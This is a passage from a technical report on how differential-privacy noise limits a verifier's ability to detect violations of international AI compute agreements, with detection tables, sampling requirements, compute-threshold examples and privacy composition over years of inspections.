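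With 46 units, ε = 0.1 and 1% false alarms, the verifier can detect a violation with a probability of at most 75%. The usual group privacy formula, which replaces ε with kε, gives too high a limit. It implies that 46 units are enough for errors of 1%, since kε only has to reach ln 99. The formula lets the probability of an alarm grow by a factor of 1.105 at every step from 1% up to 99%, which is impossible near the top. One such step from 89.6% would reach 99%, but the limit on missed violations allows a rise only to 90.6%.

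Noise with ε = 0.1 for each of 46 records protects the whole group better than a guarantee of ε = 4.6 for the group alone would. Dong and colleagues observe that no single pair of ε and δ can describe what happens to groups, and they show that when the steps are small, the limit for a group approaches the error curve of Laplace noise. Even with four steps of 0.25, the two curves differ by less than half a percentage point.

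The loose formula overstates how much an observer could learn about a group. This is safe for the developer, but a verifier that used the formula to plan inspections would expect to catch violations that the noise conceals.

### Detection under Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise, the calculation takes one line. Since mu (μ) measures the sensitivity in standard deviations of the noise, a violation of k units moves the statistic by kμ standard deviations if each unit moves it by the full sensitivity. To hold the false alarm rate at α, the verifier sets the threshold z standard deviations above the compliant value, where z is 2.33 for a rate of 1% and 1.64 for 5%. The violation has then covered kμ of the z standard deviations needed to trigger an alarm, so

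D = Φ(kμ − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. Dong and colleagues give this formula for one unit and prove that a group of k units has k times the mu. With 1% false alarms, the detection probabilities are as follows.

| Units in violation (k) | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37% |
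| 5 | 3.4% | 14% | 57% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 57% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 37% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same figures recur because k and μ affect detection only through their product, kμ. The probability of detection rises slowly at first and then much faster. At μ = 0.25, it rises by 12 percentage points when the difference grows from one unit to five, and by another 43 when it grows from five to ten. A developer that knows the noise level can therefore work out roughly how large a violation is likely to go undetected.

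Detecting a violation of k units with false positive and false negative rates of 1% requires kμ = 4.65. Dong and colleagues consider a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically not private. Catching a one-unit violation this reliably would require a μ of 4.65, well above the level they consider basically not private. At μ = 0.5, the verifier can reliably catch violations of ten units or more.

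Whether Gaussian or Laplace noise is better for a single inspection depends on what the parties hold equal. In *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) show that the two have differently shaped error curves for a single secret bit. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1.41, which for Laplace noise on a failure count means ε = 1. With 1% false alarms, an observer detects a one-unit difference 2.7% of the time through Laplace noise and 5.3% of the time through Gaussian noise. To keep false alarms and missed detections both at 1%, the difference must be 7.8 units with Laplace noise but only 6.6 with Gaussian noise, because large Gaussian errors are rarer.

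If the agreement instead specifies ε = 1 with δ at one in a million, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 4.2, and the verifier needs about 20 units. Much of that extra noise is needed to keep δ so small, and it makes both large and small violations harder to detect.

### The ratio that decides detection

The number of units k is the ratio V/Δ, where V is how far the violation moves the statistic and Δ, the sensitivity, is how far the protected secret can move it. The ratio need not be a whole number. With Gaussian noise, the probability of detection is Φ(μV/Δ − z). With Laplace noise, false-alarm and missed-detection rates of 1% require V/Δ to be at least 7.8/ε. Changing the unit of measurement doesn't affect detection, and neither does enlarging the statistic if V and Δ grow in proportion.

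Clipping can reduce the ratio V/Δ to 1 or less. If the total counts at most 10,000 chip-hours per workload, a forbidden run in a single job changes it by no more than the sensitivity. At ε = 1 with a 1% false alarm rate, the verifier then has at most a 2.7% chance of detecting the run. If the unit of protection is a whole training run, no choice of statistic can raise this limit for a single forbidden run, because the states with and without that run are neighbours by definition.

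The ratio is most favourable when the rule concerns something other than the secret. Suppose an agreement bans models that are not on an approved list, and the statistic is the number of sampled records that used such a model. The developer can change its customers, training methods and job lengths without affecting that number. One workload still changes the count by 1 if the screening software misreads it, so at ε = 1 the environment adds Laplace noise of scale 1. If 15 of the 300 sampled records used a banned model and a compliant sample would have had none, the verifier misses the violation about once in 130,000 inspections, with 1% false alarms. If only three records used one, it catches 20% of such cases, whereas the exact count would have exposed all of them. (These figures take the sample as given and leave out the luck of which records end up in it.)

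A limit on computing power is much harder to reconcile with noise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). To check such a rule, the verifier needs to know something about the size of the run, which the developer often keeps secret.

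The evidence for that secrecy is fairly strong, at least for published information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that, of 14 companies, only IBM and Writer disclose the compute used in their final training run. The developers of the models believed to use the most compute are the least open about it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source model releases, and only two met their criterion for disclosing final training compute. Some of the others reported a figure, such as GPU-hours, but without enough detail to qualify. However, a company that doesn't publish a number might still be willing to show it to an inspector.

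Suppose a developer agrees to the 10^24 limit but wants to hide the size of its largest run to within half of that. Under a distance-based definition of privacy, totals that differ by 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP are then one unit apart, and ε = 1 calls for Laplace noise of scale 0.5 × 10^24. A developer that stops exactly at the limit is compliant, and to keep its false alarm rate at 1%, the verifier has to place the threshold at almost 3 × 10^24. The noise then affects detection as follows:

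- A run of 2 × 10^24, twice the legal size, triggers an alarm 7% of the time.
- A run of 3 × 10^24, which the treaty proposal gives as the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, triggers one 54% of the time.
- Detection reaches 99% only at 4.9 × 10^24.

In practice, the noise has raised the limit to several times its written value. If the developer hid a run's size only to within 0.1 × 10^24, the verifier could detect runs above about 1.8 × 10^24 with 99% probability. The size of the violation that can go undetected grows in direct proportion to the size of the difference being hidden.

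The parties can avoid this by agreeing that no chain of neighbours crosses the limit. If the noise only has to hide differences between legal totals, the environment can output, without noise, whether the total is legal. That answer is the same for every compliant developer, so it reveals nothing about which legal total is the true one. But this agreement doesn't protect a developer that exceeds the limit by accident or through a measurement error.

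A better statistic can sometimes show whether a rule was broken without revealing the secret. The proposed treaty also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP and begins monitoring above 10^22. It estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, which is roughly 2,700 chip-hours. Suppose a developer hides a run among its ordinary workloads, in jobs small enough to escape clipping, and the verifier sees only the total chip-hours, with noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 10,000 chip-hours and ε = 1. Even if the verifier knew what the total should have been, at a 1% false-alarm rate it would catch a hidden run of 10^22 FLOP 1.3% of the time and one of 10^23 about 15% of the time. It would almost never miss a run of 10^24.

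Cankaya's draft also describes resource accounting, which compares how busy the hardware was with the work that came out of it. One such statistic would be the number of chip-hours that no declared workload accounts for. When the developer replaces a long declared job with a short one, the hours used and the hours accounted for fall together, so the difference hardly changes. If the environment can estimate the compute of any workload to within 100 chip-hours, replacing one workload with another changes the difference by at most 200. The sensitivity then falls from 10,000 to 200, and V/Δ for the 10^22 run rises from 0.27 to 13. The noise is no longer the main obstacle at that point, and errors in the 300 estimates could easily blur the result more than the noise does.

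A ratio that is good enough today may not remain good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may decrease over time. If treaty limits fall accordingly while ordinary workloads stay the same size, V shrinks while Δ stays the same. With a sensitivity of 10,000 chip-hours and ε = 1, Laplace noise prevents the verifier from reliably detecting hidden runs smaller than 78,000 chip-hours, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

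Cankaya gives a different reason to doubt that totals would be enough. Total training compute, or the split between training and everyday use, contains too little information to show whether a developer is following rules about individual workloads. Noise is also likely to do the most damage when added to totals, because one large legitimate job can change them as much as a violation does.

### Why a cleverer test does not help

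For Laplace and Gaussian noise, no test of the noisy answer does better than a simple threshold, however much talent and computing power the verifier has. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, the best test at any false alarm rate compares how probable the released value is under the two states and raises an alarm when the ratio is high enough. With either kind of noise, this ratio never falls as the released value rises, so the best test is a threshold, as Dong and colleagues show.

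The one-unit limit holds for other tests too, because the definition of differential privacy applies to every set of released values. It holds even if the verifier chooses its alarm set with full knowledge of the noise distribution, which Wasserman and Zhou's theorem explicitly allows. It also holds if the verifier randomises its decision. A randomised rule is a mixture of fixed rules, so its false alarm rate α and detection probability D are averages of theirs. If each fixed rule satisfies D ≤ e^ε × α + δ, so do the averages. Kairouz and colleagues include randomised rules in their result.

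Passing the released number to an AI model doesn't help either, because the model and the alarm rule together still only determine which released numbers trigger an alarm.

The parties might instead move the test inside the sealed environment, where it can use the exact records, and release only a verdict. This makes the output smaller but does not relax the limit. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* that, for an algorithm that answers only yes or no, the definition with δ = 0 requires that neither the probability of a yes nor the probability of a no change by more than a factor of e^ε between neighbours. If yes means alarm, these are the same two limits on D. They also show that the best private way to tell two known distributions apart, up to a constant factor in the amount of data needed, is to add up how strongly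 each record favours one distribution over the other, with each record's contribution capped, and make a noisy decision based on the sum. A test designed for one particular violation therefore still has to limit what any single record can contribute.

Laplace noise gives the best possible detection when ε is small, but not when it is large. At ε = 5 with 1% false alarms, it lets the verifier catch 83% of one-unit violations, although the limit is 99.3%. *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data* (2018) derives the strongest private tests for counts. The verifier can run all of them on a single count with noise from the Tulap distribution, a close relative of Laplace. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) extends the approach to other privacy guarantees, with noise that fits the permitted error curve exactly. With such noise, keeping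 both error rates at 1% for a one-unit violation requires ε = 4.6, compared with 7.8 for Laplace noise. The improvement is limited to values of ε that leave a single record little privacy. At ε = 0.1, where a violation must be about 78 units for the same error rates, switching from Laplace to Tulap noise gains practically nothing.

To detect violations more often at a fixed ε and false alarm rate, the verifier needs information beyond the one noisy answer. It can repeat the query with fresh noise, which adds to the privacy loss. It can also use evidence that never passed through the environment, such as a satellite photograph of an undeclared data centre or an employee's testimony. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover such evidence, so a verifier with good sources of it can tolerate much more noise than one that depends entirely on the released count.

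## How much more evidence a noisy sampled inspection needs

The detection limits so far account only for noise. A verifier that checks a random sample can also miss a violation by chance, because the sample may contain few or none of the violating records. Cankaya's formula already accounts for this chance when answers are exact and the first failure raises an alarm. As before, 300 checks detect a violation in 1% of the records with 95.1% probability, whether the developer has a million records or a trillion.

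The table below gives Cankaya's figures for exact answers. The last two columns, which are not in Cankaya's draft, show what happens if the environment adds Laplace noise to the failure count, assuming that compliant records never fail and that the verifier accepts a 1% false alarm rate.

| Records checked | Violating share ruled out if none fail (95% confidence) | Detects 0.1% share, exact | Detects 1% share, exact | Detects 1% share, ε = 1 | Detects 1% share, ε = 0.1 |
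|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 9.52% | 63.4% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 25.93% | 95.1% | 32% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 63.23% | 99.996% | 97% | 2.9% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | 95.03% | about 100% | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 10,000 | above 0.030% | 99.995% | about 100% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

At ε = 1, the noise cuts the detection probability for 300 checks from 95.1% to 32%, because the alarm threshold is 3.91 and a sample of 300 contains three violating records on average. Restoring 95% detection takes about 910 checks, three times as many as with exact answers. At ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to 39.1 and the verifier needs about 6,500 checks. Weaker noise requires fewer checks, about 470 at ε = 3 and 340 at ε = 5, but it also protects a single record much less.

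The increase comes partly from the noise and partly from chance variation in the number of violations in the sample. If that number never varied, 6.2 violations, or 620 records, would be enough for 95% detection at ε = 1. The other 290 records are needed because some samples happen to contain too few violations. At ε = 0.1, the noise alone requires 6,200 records, and sampling variation adds only about 5%.

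### What a larger sample can and cannot fix

The verifier can enlarge the sample without increasing ε, because one record still changes the count by at most 1. The noise stays the same size while the number of failures grows.

A large developer has enough GPUs to run the extra checks. Cankaya considers checking records with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. With current software, one proof for a model of 13 billion parameters takes 803 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, 300 checks take about 3 GPU-days, 910 take 8.5, and 6,500 take 60. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long. Even then, 6,500 checks would use 0.3% of one day's capacity in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. Rerunning the records in the sealed environment instead should take much less computing.

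A larger sample doesn't help if the unit of protection grows with it. If the noise has to protect a customer who owns half of all the records, the noise grows as fast as the number of failures. At ε = 1, a violation in 1% of the records then changes the count by a fiftieth of its sensitivity, so the detection probability stays near 1% at any sample size.

Very small violations are also hard to detect. If only five records in the data centre break the rules, even a verifier that checks every record at ε = 0.1 detects the violation just 1.6% of the time.

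### Why one failure stops being proof

If answers are exact and compliant records never fail the check, a single failure proves a violation. Once the environment adds Laplace noise, a compliant developer can produce any released value, so no answer is conclusive. Each failing record can multiply the odds of a violation by at most e^ε, so moving from even odds to 100 to 1 requires the equivalent of at least 4.6 failures at ε = 1 and 46 at ε = 0.1.

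Canonne and colleagues use this kind of check as an example of how much privacy can increase the number of samples a test needs. If compliant records never fail and a share α of a violator's records do, the number needed is proportional to 1/α without privacy and to 1/(αε) with it. For small ε, this is the largest increase possible, ignoring constant factors, because any test can be made private with at most about 1/ε times as much data.

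Privacy noise increases the number of checks by a smaller proportion when equipment occasionally fails. If one compliant record in a thousand fails for technical reasons, as in the earlier example, a verifier with exact counts needs about 770 checks and an alarm threshold of four failures to keep false alarms below 1% and detect a 1% violation with 95% probability. Noise at ε = 1 raises the requirement to about 1,170 checks, an increase of roughly half, compared with a factor of three when equipment never fails. At ε = 0.1, the verifier needs about 7,300 checks, most of them because of the noise.

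### The most evidence a private check can yield

*Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that applies to every private method, not just to noisy counts. It measures evidence with an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one if the developer complies. An e-value of 100 is 100-to-1 evidence against compliance. A verifier that raises an alarm only at 100 or above has a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

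Let P be the distribution of check results for a compliant developer and Q the distribution for a particular violator. The strength of a test is the average logarithm of its e-value when the data come from Q. For any test with δ = 0 and for every sample size,

average log evidence per record ≤ minimum over Q′ of [ KL(Q′‖P) + ε × TV(Q′, Q) ]

Here Q′ can be any distribution of check results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log evidence against P that one record from Q′ provides without privacy. It is infinite if Q′ can produce a result that is impossible under P. TV, the total variation distance, is the smallest share of records that must change to turn data from one distribution into data from the other.

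In the proof, a violator swaps some records so that the data look as if they came from Q′. By group privacy, each swap changes the log evidence by at most ε, and the average share of swapped records is TV(Q′, Q). The swapped data can provide no more than KL(Q′‖P) of evidence per record. The evidence per record is therefore at most ε·TV(Q′, Q) + KL(Q′‖P) for any Q′, and the Q′ that minimizes this sum gives the tightest limit. Jacobsen and colleagues also show that private tests can come arbitrarily close to this limit with a large enough sample.

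The paper doesn't discuss AI inspections, so the following figures are a new application of the theorem and not a result of its authors. Take the check that compliant records never fail, and a violator for whom a share p of records fail. If Q′ includes any failures, KL(Q′‖P) is infinite. The minimum is therefore at Q′ = P, where KL is zero and TV is p, which gives

average log evidence per record ≤ ε × p

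At ε = 1 and a violating share of p = 1%, each record checked adds at most 0.01 to the average log evidence. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so average log evidence equivalent to 100 to 1 requires at least about 460 checks. Lowering either ε to 0.1 or the violating share to 0.1%, with the other unchanged, raises that minimum to about 4,600.

These minimums are lower than the 910 checks calculated above because they only require the evidence to be strong enough on average, and a test that meets that requirement will still miss many violations. For 1% false alarms and 95% detection, another result in the paper gives a minimum of about 418 checks on average, even for tests that continue across inspections until they have enough evidence. With a fixed sample size, the strongest private test in *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data* needs about 910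 checks, practically the same number as a simple threshold on a count with Laplace noise.

### Clipped likelihood ratios

The test that approaches the limit starts from each record's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record's result is for the violator than for a compliant developer. Without privacy, the verifier would multiply all the ratios. A failure that is impossible under compliance has an infinite ratio, so changing one record could overturn the verdict.

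Jacobsen and colleagues therefore clip each ratio to a range whose upper end is e^ε times its lower end, chosen so that the expected value under compliance is exactly one. If compliant records always pass the check, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as e^ε. In that case the product of these values depends only on the number of failures, so the clipped test contains the same information as the failure count.

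When noise is added to the logarithm of the product, converting back turns positive errors into much larger changes than negative ones, so the noise multiplies the product by a factor that averages more than one. With Laplace noise of the scale that privacy requires, that average would be infinite. Jacobsen and colleagues solve this by giving each record slightly less weight, which permits smaller noise, and then dividing the noisy product by the average factor. In the example with ε = 1 and a 1% share, this raises the number of checks needed for average evidence of 100 to 1 from 460 to about 690. The relative increase disappears as samples grow, but it matters for an inspection that samples only a few hundred records.

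Clipping also explains when privacy requires little extra data. Canonne and colleagues clip the logarithm of each ratio at ε. They show that if none of these logarithms exceeds ε before clipping, a private test needs the same amount of data as an ordinary one, up to a constant factor. If one in a thousand compliant records fails and one in a hundred violating records does, the largest ratio is 10, so this applies when ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If compliant records never fail, the ratio for a failure is infinite and no ε is large enough.

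### When privacy is nearly free

Privacy noise increases the required sample by the smallest percentage when each record provides little evidence and the verifier needs a large sample anyway. Suppose an agreement allows at most half of a developer's workloads to be training, and the verifier wants to detect a share of 51%. With exact counts, a 1% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, it needs about 39,400 records. Laplace noise at ε = 1 adds fewer than ten records to that, and noise at ε = 0.1 adds about 800, or 2%. The increase is small even at ε = 0.1 because the noise has a standard deviation of 14, while random sampling already gives the count a standard deviation of about 100.

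Canonne and colleagues give a general formula for checks with two possible results. The amount of data needed is proportional to the larger of two numbers, one that doesn't depend on ε and one that grows as 1/ε. For telling a fair coin from one with a bias of α, these numbers are 1/α² and 1/(αε), so even strong privacy (a small ε) adds little to the data needed, as long as ε is no smaller than α.

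When each record can give one of three results, the best test can depend on ε. Canonne and colleagues describe a case in which one result never occurs under compliance and rarely occurs under violation, while another is common under both but slightly more common under violation. In an inspection, the first could be direct proof that a banned model ran, and the second an unusual pattern of memory use. In one version of their example, proof appears in 0.2% of the violator's records, and the pattern appears in 50.9%, compared with 50% under compliance. Ignoring constant factors, a verifier with exact answers needs 1,000 records if it counts only the proof. At ε = 0.01, that test would need 100,000 records, but a test that counts both signs would need only 20,000. An inspection plan designed for exact answers may therefore use the wrong test once the environment adds noise.

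Verifiers may also want to compare a whole distribution with a declaration, such as the share of jobs in each of thousands of categories. Cai, Daskalakis and Kamath (2017), in *Priv'IT*, warn against adding noise to every category count and then running an ordinary test. In a small sample, most categories appear once or not at all, and the useful evidence lies in the few that appear twice, which noise of scale 10 hides. For 10,000 categories, adding noise this way raises the minimum sample by about a factor of ten, ignoring constants and the effect of ε.

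Their remedy first uses noisy counts to reject distributions that are blatantly wrong in some category. If no category is blatantly wrong, one record can change the overall measure of disagreement only slightly, so the test can compute that measure from exact counts and randomise only the verdict. The number of extra samples needed becomes negligible once ε is at least about the square root of the deviation the verifier wants to detect. For a deviation of 1%, that means an ε of about 0.1, again ignoring constants.

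Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Private Identity Testing for High-Dimensional Distributions*, find an even more favourable range of ε for records with many yes-or-no features. Their fast test needs little extra data for privacy once ε is about as large as the deviation to be detected, so an ε of 0.01 could be enough for a deviation of 1%. The privacy guarantee holds for any data, but the accuracy guarantee assumes that the features of a record are independent of each other. The accuracy guarantee is therefore a weak basis for an inspection, because a developer trying to evade detection can choose workloads whose features are closely related.

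Formulas that ignore constants can also mislead. *The Test of Tests* (Kazan, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much more data a private test needs at realistic sample sizes. Its method makes any existing test private by splitting the data into groups, running the test on each group and adding noise to the number of rejections. Each record affects only one group, so it can change that number by at most 1. With a 5% false alarm rate and ε = 1, the private version needs at most 5 times as much data as the ordinary test for 80% detection, and at most 6 times as much for 95%. At ε = 0.1, these limits rise to 44 and 52 times.

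Adjusting the groups to the particular test reduced the amount of data needed. A standard test of an average that needed 20 data points without privacy needed 70 at ε = 1 and 420 at ε = 0.1. These increases, by factors of 3.5 and 21, are close to the 3 and 22 for the failure count above, although the tests and error rates differ. The best settings usually had many tiny groups with weak tests instead of a few groups with reliable ones. Kazan and colleagues also compared their method with a specialised test that has a better formula for large samples. In one setting, with a false alarm rate of about 50% for both, their method needed 65 data points to reach 80% detection and the specialised test needed 6,500.

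### Why random sampling adds little privacy

A random sample seems to offer a way to avoid most of these costs. If the verifier doesn't know whether the ministry's record is in the sample, an answer about the sample reveals less about that record. Researchers call this privacy amplification by sampling. When the sample contains a fraction η of all the records and the noise gives ε for a sampled record, the guarantee for any record in the full collection is

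ε′ = ln(1 + η × (e^ε − 1))

*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) notes that, when ε and the sampling rate η are small, sampling reduces ε roughly in proportion to η. For larger ε the gain is smaller but can still be large. If the verifier checks one record in a thousand, noise with ε = 4.67 for the sampled records gives ε′ = 0.1 for the whole collection. About 360 checks would then detect a 1% violation with 95% probability, instead of 6,500. The large fleet in Cankaya's example processes 17 billion requests a day. A daily sample of about 11,000 is one request in 1.6 million, so even noise with ε = 12 would give ε′ = 0.1.

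These gains depend on keeping the sample secret from whoever receives the answer. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), a study of a data-sharing tool with an option for amplification, says not to use that option if someone's presence in the sample can leak, if the sample isn't truly random, or if the population size is an overestimate. In Cankaya's design, the verifier chooses which hashes to challenge, so it knows the sample. The guarantee for a record in the sample is therefore still ε = 4.67, which is almost no protection.

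The hashes hide what the records contain, but they may not hide whose records they are. The verifier notes when each hash arrives, and the developer may publish a list of which hashes belong to which kinds of data. If the verifier knows from other intelligence when the ministry used the data centre, it can challenge hashes from that period. Records outside the sample are completely protected against this one answer, since the answer doesn't depend on them, but the verifier chooses which records are in the sample.

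The sealed environment could instead draw the sample and keep it from the verifier. It would also have to withhold the hashes it checked, which Cankaya's design reports by default. The developer would still learn the sample, because it has to supply the records, and the verifier would need assurance that the developer hadn't influenced the draw.

Even a secret sample would do little to protect the privacy of large customers. A customer who owns 1% of the records has a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300, just as 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of records. The verifier can therefore safely assume that the answer includes that customer's data.

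## How privacy loss adds up over years of inspections

Noise that hides a secret in one inspection may not hide it over many. Suppose an inspection takes place every quarter for ten years. Each time, the environment checks one record from each of the developer's 300 workloads and releases the number of failures with Laplace noise of scale 1, which gives ε = 1 per inspection for each workload. The defence ministry's workload runs throughout, and its record fails every time. One noisy count hides this fairly well. But the noise is fresh each time, so when the verifier averages all 40 counts, positive and negative errors tend to cancel and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1.4 to 0.22. A verifier that knows the results for the other 299 workloads can then be almost certain that the ministry's records failed.

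Subtraction also works on answers from different dates. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that sees the number of employees in cancer treatment rise on the day someone joins the company. A failure count that rises in the quarter when the ministry signs its contract exposes the ministry in the same way.

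Composition rules combine the privacy losses from several answers into a total. The parties can agree on a limit for that total, called the privacy budget, and use that limit to calculate how much noise each inspection needs.

### Four ways to add up the loss

Basic composition adds the epsilons. The 40 noise values are independent, so the probability of a whole series of answers is the product of their individual probabilities. If each probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε between neighbouring inputs, the product can change by a factor of at most e^(40ε). Forty inspections at ε = 1 therefore have a total ε of 40, which is practically no privacy guarantee.

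To keep the total privacy loss at 1, each inspection can use only ε = 0.025, which requires Laplace noise of scale 40. By the earlier formula, k = 2 × ln 50 / ε, the smallest violation a single inspection can then catch with 1% false alarms and 1% missed violations is about 313 units. The developer has only 300 workloads, so the verifier couldn't achieve those error rates even if every workload failed.

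Steinke shows that basic composition is exact for the worst possible series of answers, so a better proof can't reduce the noise. But the worst series requires all 40 noise values to be positive, which happens about once in a trillion. Usually some answers point towards the truth and others away from it. The privacy loss of an answer is the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds between two neighbouring inputs. With ε = 0.1 per inspection, the total loss after 40 inspections can reach 4, but its average is at most 0.2 and its standard deviation at most 0.63.

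Advanced composition makes use of this by ignoring very unlikely series, with total probability δ. For any chosen δ, the total is

ε_total = ½ × Σε² + √(2 × ln(1/δ) × Σε²)

where Σε² is the sum of the squared epsilons of the individual inspections. When the epsilons are small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of inspections. At δ = 10^-5, the formula gives a lower total than simple addition only after about 23 inspections, so a five-year agreement would gain nothing from it. Over ten years, it reduces the smallest violation that one inspection reliably catches from 313 units to 242.

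Concentrated differential privacy tracks the loss more closely. It requires the average of e^(tZ), where Z is the privacy loss, to be at most e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every positive t. The average would equal this limit if Z were normally distributed with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The ρ values of successive answers add up. An answer with privacy parameter ε adds at most ε²/2 to the total, and one with Gaussian noise adds μ²/2. The parties can then convert the total ρ back to an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)). The related Rényi differential privacy sets a separate limit for each t.

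For Gaussian noise, Dong and colleagues give a rule that involves no approximation:

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₄₀²)

Forty equal inspections multiply mu by √40, or about 6.3. They also give an exact conversion to epsilon and delta:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

The table compares the rules for 40 equal inspections. The guarantee in the first four rows is a total ε of 1, with δ = 10^-5 except under basic composition, where δ is zero.

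| Rule and noise | Total budget | Standard deviation of noise per inspection | Smallest violation one inspection catches with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Laplace | ε = 1 | 57 | 313 units |
| Advanced, Laplace | ε = 1 | 44 | 242 units |
| Concentrated, Gaussian | ε = 1 | 31 | 144 units |
| Gaussian, exact conversion | ε = 1 (μ = 0.27) | 24 | 110 units |
| Gaussian | μ = 1 (ε = 4.38) | 6.3 | 29 units |

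The drop from 313 units to 110 requires the developer to accept only the small allowance δ. The further drop to 29 comes from a weaker privacy guarantee. A total μ of 1 corresponds to ε = 4.38 at δ = 10^-5, so μ = 1 and ε = 1 are not equal budgets. If an observer starts at even odds on whether the ministry's record always fails and then sees all 40 answers, their best guess is right 69% of the time with a total μ of 1, compared with about 53% under the Laplace plan in the first row. The calculations that follow use a total μ of 1, which Dong and colleagues regard as borderline.

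### Violations that last and violations that don't

Averaging answers over many inspections can reveal a lasting violation as well as a lasting secret. If the developer keeps a banned model running for a year, adding k failures to the count in every quarterly inspection, the verifier can average the four answers and halve the standard deviation of the noise. The verifier can then detect the violation with 1% errors when k is about 15, compared with 29 for a single quarter. After ten years, a k of about 5 is enough.

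Let N be the number of inspections that share the budget equally, m the number in which the violation is present, α the false alarm rate and β the probability of missing the violation. With z_α and z_β as the matching points on the bell curve (2.33 for 1%), the smallest violation the verifier can detect is

k = (z_α + z_β) / μ × √(N / m)

where μ is the total budget. For 40 inspections, a total mu of 1 and 1% errors, the formula gives the following.

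| Duration of the violation | Failures needed in each inspection | Failures over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 29 | 29 |
| One year | 15 | 59 |
| Three years | 8.5 | 102 |
| Five years | 6.6 | 132 |
| Ten years | 4.7 | 186 |

The last column shows that a developer that spreads its violation over a year can commit twice as much in total, at the same risk of detection, as one that violates within a single quarter. This matters most when the harm depends on the total, as with computing power used in a forbidden training run. If a run is useful only when it finishes within a quarter, the developer has to accept the higher risk of detection.

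But a run that finishes within a quarter also gives the verifier only one noisy answer. Later inspections can't help, because their answers contain no information about that run. The noise in that one answer also has to be large enough to protect the developer's lasting secrets for ten years.

The 1% false alarm rate in these figures is for a single test. If the verifier tests every quarter's answer at that rate, a compliant developer has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Keeping that chance at 1% over the decade raises the smallest one-quarter violation the verifier can reliably catch from 29 units to about 37.

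### Secrets that last and evidence that is new

The ministry's workload needs so much noise because it can change all 40 answers, while a workload that runs for one quarter can change only one. Steinke notes that the data holder can scale Laplace noise to the largest total change one workload can make across all the answers, instead of multiplying the noise by the number of answers. If no workload lasts longer than a quarter, noise of scale 1 at every inspection gives each workload a total ε of 1 over the ten years. A single inspection then catches a violation of 7.8 units instead of 313. With Gaussian noise and a total mu of 1, it catches 4.7 units instead of 29.

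Workloads that last a year fall in between. Each can appear in four inspections, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of 4, and a single inspection catches 31 units. Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 2, and the verifier catches 9.3 units. The parties therefore have an incentive to limit how long a workload counts as the same one, but a developer that wants more noise has a reason to exaggerate how long its workloads last.

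Methods and architectures are harder to protect because they outlast the workloads that use them. Even if every training job is new each quarter, all of them may use the same number format, and each inspection then provides another measurement of the format's effect on the failure count. Noise meant to protect such a secret must be large enough to hide it across all 40 answers combined.

Data from one inspection can also depend on data from earlier ones. *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations* (Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2017) studies an observer who knows how data in one period relate to data in the next. It models this relationship as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. It finds that the privacy loss for a single period can keep growing as more answers are released, although in some cases it approaches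 a ceiling.

Suppose the ministry runs a new job each quarter, and the job has the same result as the previous quarter's job 90% of the time. If each answer has ε = 0.1, the privacy loss for one quarter's result can reach 0.49 from the answers up to and including that quarter. Later answers also give hints about that result, which raises the limit to 0.87, however long the inspections continue. If the result never changed, the loss would have no limit and could reach 4 after 40 inspections. Treating quarters as separate can therefore understate the loss several times over, even when every job is new. An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (2016), proposes ways to adapt existing noise so that the loss stays bounded, but the developer has to know or assume the pattern of correlation.

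### Several verifiers

The composition rules also apply when different parties receive the answers. Steinke points out that data holders don't have to coordinate for the rules to hold, because each can add its own noise. But the losses add up if the recipients share what they learn.

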